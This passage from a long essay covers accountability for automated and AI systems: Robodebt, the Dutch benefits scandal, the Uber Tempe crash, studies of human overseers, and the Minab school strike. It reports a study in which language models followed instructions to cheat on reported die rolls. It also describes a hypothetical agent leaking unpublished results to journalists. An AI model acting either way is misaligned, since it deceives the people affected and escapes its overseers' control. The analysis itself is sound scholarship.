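The judge could assess only the evidence the parties had put before him. Ministers had also refused to give the Senate the legal advice behind the scheme. In the Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), a Senate committee called for a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. A new government set one up in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The commission received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard from 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

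The documents showed that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not make clear that the scheme would rely on averaging or need new legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department left it in draft. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this description in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, his statement on receiving the report in July 2023.

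Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department, described the omission from the cabinet proposal as an oversight. The commission concluded that she had known the proposal was misleading and kept quiet because her minister wanted the plan and it would not save enough money without averaging, according to InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023). The minister, Morrison, who was then responsible for social services, testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice, but the commission rejected this as untrue.

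It also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Another minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly defended the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert argued that ministers must support government policy in public, but the commission replied that nothing compels them to make statements they know to be false. The minister Bill Shorten read this reply out to reporters (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*).

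### What happened to the people it named

A sealed chapter of the report referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. They were Morrison, Campbell and four other officials, but the public did not officially learn their names until 2026. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017.

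Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Withnell knew the plan would be unaffordable if staff had to investigate each case before averaging. The commission cleared the other four of corruption, a narrower question than whether they behaved badly. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to notice that the advice was misleading.

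Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. The watchdog thought the admissible evidence was too weak for a criminal trial because key admissions the two made during its investigation could not be used against them. An inquiry can force people to answer partly because the law limits how prosecutors may use their answers. An inquiry can supply the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability requires, and a prosecution can supply the penalty, but here the way investigators obtained the explanation made the penalty harder to impose.

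In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the service's code of conduct. Campbell and the others who had already left faced no further penalty. Morrison, Tudge and Robert had left parliament by then. In 2026 the attorney-general announced that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission was finished. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

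The inquiry did more for the people who had received the demands. Their lawyers used its findings to appeal against the 2021 settlement and add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement with 475 million dollars in compensation. After the litigation funder takes 35 million, that leaves an average of roughly 3,500 dollars for each of about 125,000 registered claimants, though individual shares will differ. People who became mentally ill after a relative's debt-related death can now claim too. The whole scheme has cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

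Justice Jonathan Beach, who approved the settlement, called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration and an abrogation of ministerial responsibility". But because the parties settled, the court never tried the misfeasance claim and has not found any official liable.

### The Dutch risk model

Dutch working parents pay for childcare and get much of the cost back from a benefits office within the tax administration. From 2013 the office used a risk model to choose which applications to examine. The model, trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, gave each new application a score between 0 and 1. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones.

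Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials could not see why an application had scored highly. An official who knew that a family had claimed an unusual number of childcare hours could have checked the hours. Without knowing the reason for the score, she had little choice but to ask for contracts, invoices and bank statements and look for anything wrong. Parents knew even less, because the office did not tell them that a model had selected them. Some later asked for their files and received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

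One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, since the office needed to know only whether an applicant was living in the country legally. In 2021 it fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros. The fine also covered records of dual nationality that the office had no reason to keep, and searches by nationality for organised fraud. In 2022 it fined the administration another 3.7 million euros for a blacklist of more than 270,000 people suspected of fraud, and both fines were paid by one part of the state to another.

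Families could also come under suspicion without the model. Officials investigated whole childminding agencies by hand, and in 2014 they stopped payments to around 300 families who used a single agency. Under the harshest rule, which did not involve software, the office reclaimed the entire benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. A family that had received 10,000 euros and was 200 euros short on its own contribution could owe all 10,000. If officials decided that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, the family could also lose the right to an ordinary repayment plan.

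The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. It later acknowledged that it had kept to that reading for too long.

Parents lost jobs, homes and marriages. More than 2,000 children from affected families spent time in care, although Statistics Netherlands compared them with similar families and found no evidence that the scandal had increased the number. By 2025 about 69,000 parents had applied for redress and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least 30,000 euros. That is far more per person than in Australia, but many parents were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

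### A government resigns

In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that the benefits office had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The committee had questioned Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the office who wrote a memo in March 2017 advising that the office had wronged families who used one childcare agency and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on the memo, and members of parliament did not see it until October 2020. Palmen later became the junior minister in charge of redress.

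The whole Dutch government resigned on 15 January 2021. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, won the election in March and led the next government. About a week before the resignation, prosecutors had declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law gives state bodies immunity for their governing tasks. The collective resignation was a consequence, but it did not show who had done what. As in Australia, officials could blame ministers for wanting savings or tougher action on fraud, and ministers could blame officials for not warning them. This is the problem of many hands, and to the parents it must have felt much like Arendt's rule by nobody.

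### What the learned model added

"When is automated decision making legitimate?", a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, distinguishes automating rules that people have already written from training software to copy past human judgements or predict an outcome. Robodebt automated a written rule. The chapter warns that programmers may translate a policy wrongly, but Robodebt's programmers seem to have translated it faithfully, and the policy itself was unlawful. The Dutch model learned from applications that officials had already judged. If those officials had been more suspicious of foreign parents, the model could have learned the same bias without anyone writing it as a rule.

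Robodebt continued because the people who understood what was wrong with it could not stop it, and some of those who could have stopped it preferred not to ask. Inscrutability can't have been the reason, since the arithmetic was easy to check. Recipients could refute the figures with payslips, tribunal members rejected the method, and government lawyers had warned against it before it began.

Without reasons, Dutch officials found it harder to notice when the model was wrong about a family, and families found it harder to object to being selected. The missing reasons also created what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a public accountability gap. If the official's screen had shown "not a Dutch national" as a reason, somebody might have complained sooner. That is uncertain, though, because officials were openly searching by nationality in their other fraud work. The nationality input was also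 secret rather than inscrutable, since the regulator could discover it by asking what information went into the model, even if nobody could say how much it had mattered in a particular case.

The model probably made the selection of families worse, but the rule that ruined them was one anyone could read. Replacing the model with a simple points table would have helped some families avoid suspicion, but it would not have reduced any of the 10,000-euro demands.

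### The SyRI ruling

A court can stop the use of software without understanding how it works, as one did with another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI combined data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to them. It said that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but the judges could not check this.

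In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, because the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The state did not appeal. The court held the government's secrecy against it, whereas British courts had made subpostmasters bear the consequences of the Post Office's secrecy. But the ruling was about the legislation, and did not establish whom SyRI had wrongly flagged or who had chosen its indicators.

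Inquiries are better suited to that kind of question because they can follow a policy through several departments over many years and don't depend on somebody having the money to sue. A government also can't end an inquiry by cancelling one person's debt. The Dutch committee could examine the conduct of the judges, which the Council of State was unlikely to do in its own rulings on parents' appeals. But inquiries came late in both countries, after the schemes had collapsed, and they needed politicians willing to set them up.

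### A letter that was not a decision

An automated system can also leave it unclear whether anyone has made a decision at all. The Federal Court of Australia considered such a case in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about 821,000 dollars in tax and 335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template and had a computer system send Pintarich the resulting letter, which the official had not read. In the letter, the office agreed to accept 839,115.43 dollars, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then said the letter had been a mistake, and in 2016 it refused to cancel most of the interest.

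All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them ruled for the tax office because they thought a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion and then express it, and nobody had reached one about the interest. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

Justice Duncan Kerr disagreed because the official had the authority to cancel the interest, was doing his ordinary job and had sent something that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr compared him to a person who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. If agencies could disown such letters, he argued, nobody could rely on them. He also doubted that the problem would stay rare, because the expectation that a decision involves human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact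 of the past". In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear an appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

The majority's test creates a problem for fully automated systems. Courts review decisions, so the less anyone thinks about a case, the harder it may become to find a decision to review. The test could also work against an agency, since a person with a Robodebt notice might argue that nobody had decided she owed anything. The majority accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal question, so the ruling's reach is uncertain. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, argues for a more flexible reading of "decision".

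### Reform by late 2026

Parliament can avoid the problem by passing a law that treats a computer's output as somebody's decision. In its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells departments that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision, and that the law must name a position, such as the minister or the head of the department, with ultimate responsibility for it. The woman with the 5,525-dollar debt would then have a decision to challenge and an official responsible for it. However, a person still might not have looked at her case, and having a minister and a department head in charge from the beginning did not prevent Robodebt.

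The Royal Commission recommended a general law on automated decisions, but Australia still does not have one. The government consulted the public in late 2024 and early 2025, and has since asked the attorney-general to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements and make them explain automated decisions to the people affected, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support it. Separately, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must include information about automated decisions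 in their privacy policies.

Automation in welfare has continued. Santow and Sacher (2026) objected in June that a bill on disability support would allow automated decisions with very few safeguards. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that Parliament passed the bill in August amid government denials about automation. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of the harshest automated penalties for people on unemployment benefits were due to resume in late October. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply social security policy correctly. It says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving staff training, but welfare advocates say it has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions.

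## The person left in charge: drivers, overseers and military commanders, 2018 to 2026

Australia's legislative drafters now want a senior official to be responsible for what a government computer decides. Cars, banks and armies usually also have someone more junior who watches the machine and should step in when it goes wrong. This person often gets the blame first, although experiments suggest that people miss many of a machine's mistakes.

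### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running a self-driving system that Uber was testing hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) runs roughly as follows:

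| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser sensor picks her up, and the system calls her an unknown object that will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the car plans to steer around her |
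| 1.2 | She becomes a bicycle in the car's path, and it is too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

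When the system detected the emergency, it did not brake or alert Vasquez for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could no longer do so, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

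The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

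Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for about five of the last six seconds. She had looked there for a third of the time the car was moving, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. But her lawyers said at her plea hearing that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

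The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

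Uber had made complacency more likely. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. A camera filmed her, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at hers before the crash. Arizona's committee on self-driving cars met only twice, and the state collected no safety data from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

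Prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

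### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, even if that operator had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

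One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers reported "human error", but Elish points out that managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

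Vasquez only partly fits this description. The operators at Three Mile Island were paying attention, but their instruments misled them. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking up, and investigators found that she had a clear view for all of the 5.6 seconds. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal's blog post, asks whether anyone could reasonably have responded in an instant. Nobody could have responded to an alert that came a fifth of a second before the impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert.

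So it seems fair that Vasquez answered for not watching. But she was the only person who faced a criminal charge, which fits Elish's idea. Somebody at Uber had decided to delay braking for a second, and somebody had decided that one person in the car was enough. They had time to think about these decisions, which Vasquez did not have in the last few seconds.

The NTSB established what Uber had done, but it does not assign blame, and the law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury considered its share of the fault. Like Australia's anti-corruption inquiry into Robodebt, the NTSB obtained an explanation but could not impose a penalty.

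### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury did divide the fault in a similar case. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

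McGee had already settled with the victims, and only Tesla was on trial. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he had been pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

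In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The appeal is still pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, which represents businesses, has asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would in effect require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the reduced punitive damages would be about 128 million dollars.

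The jury found McGee mostly at fault but still made Tesla pay, because the company could have expected that some drivers would stop watching the road. The verdict shows that a company can be liable even when the driver was careless. It does not show that Arizona's prosecutors should have charged Uber, because a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court has to find each defendant guilty or not guilty.

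### Do overseers catch mistakes?

Like drivers, other people stop checking a machine that usually works. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow its advice as those advised by one programmed to be fair.

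Kyra Wilson and three colleagues found much the same in 2025, when they asked 528 people to choose job candidates. With neutral AI advice or none, the participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI was severely biased towards either group, they followed its advice in about 90% of cases.

Mistakes are easier to count in medicine. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those whose advice was correct. Although they were trained and free to ignore the advice, they let many of the errors through. The trial had no group without advice, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

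Overseers may also lose the skills they need. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that points out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that the clinics' doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22% when they worked without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

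People do catch a system's mistakes when they have information it lacks. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they overruled the faulty scores more often than the correct ones. They could check the scores against the caller's account and the family's records. A loan officer who sees only a score and the form it was based on has much less information to check it against.

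*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that adding a human overseer doesn't justify using an opaque tool, because the overseer needs the system's reasons to weigh its output. The hotline case suggests that this is a little too strong, since staff there could recognise a bad score, though only when they had other information and time to read it.

Overruling the machine more often is not a solution either, because it can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a loan model decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors, which is better than many people manage, but also reverses one in ten of the 950 correct decisions. That removes 25 errors and adds 95, leaving 120. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of them was better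 alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is a problem for human oversight, since organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff.

### What people ask machines to do

These studies assume that the overseer wants the right result. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested what happens when people can gain from a wrong result. Participants reported a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported it themselves, about 95% were honest.

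Others had to let a machine report their die rolls for them. Some of them wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", and about three quarters of these people stayed honest. Another group only set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. They could favour profit without telling the machine to lie, and no more than 16% of them chose full accuracy.

In another part of the study, people wrote instructions for either another person or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked other people to. But the models were far more likely to carry out instructions to cheat fully, which many of the human agents refused to do. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat on this task reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

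Rolling a die for a small sum is very different from making decisions in a bank or an army, but the result suggests that a vague instruction can make dishonesty easier to live with. If a sales manager tells an AI agent to maximise revenue and it misleads customers, the manager can say that nobody asked it to. This resembles the moral comfort that Whitman finds in the ordeal. But the manager can choose how vague to be, so it would be a mistake to accept a vague instruction as an excuse.

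### Article 14 of the AI Act

European law relies heavily on overseers. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice odd behaviour, interpret the output, decide not to follow it, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Another article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

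Under the Act, if a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, the deployer generally may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not cover military systems. For systems such as credit scoring, the delay to December 2027 applies to these requirements too.

Article 14 sensibly sets out what an overseer must be able to do, but it does not expressly require anyone to count how many errors the overseer catches. The experiments measured what overseers actually did, and the Pakistani doctors had training and the freedom to disagree. A bank could fairly cheaply measure how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping some applications with known wrong scores into their queue. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into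 baggage scans.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of how rescue workers and soldiers could direct swarms of drones, Longo (2026) warns that when organisations turn such rules into procedures, the requirement to oversee can become a box to confirm on a screen. The operator keeps the formal responsibility but loses any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. The system still has a human overseer on paper, and the organisation has a specific person to blame after an accident.

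### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and arms control campaigners use the term "meaningful human control" to distinguish real oversight from a person merely pressing a button. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests for it in 2018, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

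Tracking covers immediate reasons, such as a need to slow down now, and longer-term ones, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car may handle every junction perfectly and still drive faster than its owner wanted.

The Uber car failed the tracking test because it was set up to respond too late to a person crossing the road, which is a very good reason to brake. It responded better to Uber's reason for avoiding false alarms. The car might still have passed the tracing test, because Uber's engineers knew how the braking worked and could explain why they had designed it that way. If so, there was no responsibility gap in Tempe, even though the car was not under meaningful control. The engineers understood the system well enough to answer for it, but prosecutors charged the safety driver instead.

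Neither test requires a person to approve each action, which matters for AI agents. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every reply would save her little work, but if she only read a monthly summary, she might learn too late that the agent had been sending unpublished results to journalists. They suggest that she set rules in advance, tell the agent which messages to refer to her, and revise the rules after checking its work.

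They argue that she would then be strictly answerable, in Kiener's sense, for the agent's mistakes, because she had the chance to take precautions. That seems fair, since she gains from not having to watch the agent. But the arrangement depends on good rules, and experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that some people would rather set a convenient goal than spell out what their agent may not do.

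### Command responsibility

Under the long-standing doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires that the commander had effective control over the forces and knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing crimes or about to. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for investigation.

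These conditions resemble the ordinary conditions for blame, which are control and knowledge, but "should have known" means that a commander cannot escape responsibility by avoiding bad news. It can still be hard to decide where that responsibility ends. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, of crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because they thought the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate his troops from another country.

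The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to machines because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. Most war crimes also require intent or something close to it, so a soldier who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks has usually not committed one. If software contributes to the mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. This argument resembles Robert Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons, but it depends on the wording of the law, not on the machine's independence.

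Commanders also have duties of their own under the law of war, which requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Someone who approves a target without checking it may have broken this rule, whether the suggestion came from an analyst or a program. What counts as feasible depends on the time available, so software that suggests targets faster than people can check them makes this duty harder to meet. An army that shortens the time for checking should not be able to use the lack of time as a defence.

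### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Most of the dead were children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from about 150 to 175. US officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said an American investigation had found the United States responsible.

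American forces were choosing and striking targets very quickly with the Maven Smart System, a program by the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. It can suggest targets, rank them and help choose weapons, and it reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the system also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds over 24 hours.

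The school may have become a target without an automated system suggesting it. It stood within a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Albergotti's sources thought the compound was probably on a list of targets that the military had compiled over decades. Later satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, and an internet search would have shown that the school was there. Human reviewers normally check such targets again in the last day or two before a strike. They could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

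Early reports blamed people. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, which relays the New York Times, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed this on to the regional command, and that officials thought AI was an "unlikely" cause. The Los Angeles Times later reported, as The Decoder recounts, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share data.

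In September Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review who blamed faulty intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The cuts affected the teams that help commanders avoid harming civilians, partly by listing schools and other places they must not strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced these teams by 90%, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes.

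Some accounts went further than this evidence. The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's list of causes fairly, but its headline names only one of them. Relying too much on AI is a human error, and the software would have recommended the school if its data described the school as part of a military base. The earlier and later reports may both be right, because the data could have been wrong before any software used it, and the software could have made people less likely to check again. Nobody has shown publicly whether the strike would have gone ahead without Maven.

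Claude's part is even less clear. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September).

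The Pentagon has disclosed the least. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike. It also delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. It had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The public does not know who approved the target, what Maven showed them or how long they looked at it.

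David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does little to settle who was responsible. An officer who approved the target from an out-of-date file would have made the final decision only in the sense that the Australian tax official did when sending a letter without reading it. If the Pentagon eventually names only that officer, he or she could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for those who let the data go stale, ignored the analyst's note or cut the teams that might have noticed the school.

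The families in Minab have few places to demand an answer. The UN mission can report what it finds but cannot punish anyone. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court. That leaves mainly Congress and the American military courts, which both depend on findings that the Pentagon controls.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules, with a report due to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

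The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus. In November 2025, 156 countries in one of its committees voted for a resolution calling for the talks on autonomous weapons to be completed. The United States and Russia were among the five countries that voted against it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026 that would ban weapons that work without human control and regulate other autonomous weapons.

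Even a strong treaty of this kind might not have applied in Minab. The draft rules concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but Maven recommends targets to people, who decide whether to fire ordinary missiles. A separate series of summits has considered military AI more broadly, including software that advises commanders. At the summit in Spain in February 2026, three weeks before the strike, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed non-binding principles that affirm human responsibility for such systems. The United States and China did not endorse them.

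## Who pays when an AI system causes harm: liability law, 2022 to 2026

The families in Minab have few places to take a claim, but someone hurt by a commercial AI system can usually sue the company that sold or used it. Such claims are hard to win under ordinary negligence law when nobody can trace how the system produced its output. Courts and legislators have made some of these claims easier to win, mostly by giving less weight to the system's internal workings. From 9 December 2026, new European rules on defective products will cover software, though not most financial losses.

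### One injury under negligence law

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses a phone app that reads her glucose sensor and uses a neural network to suggest how much insulin to take before dinner. It usually suggests about 6 units, but one evening it suggests 14. She takes them, passes out on the stairs and breaks her hip. To win compensation for negligence, she must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by being careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury.

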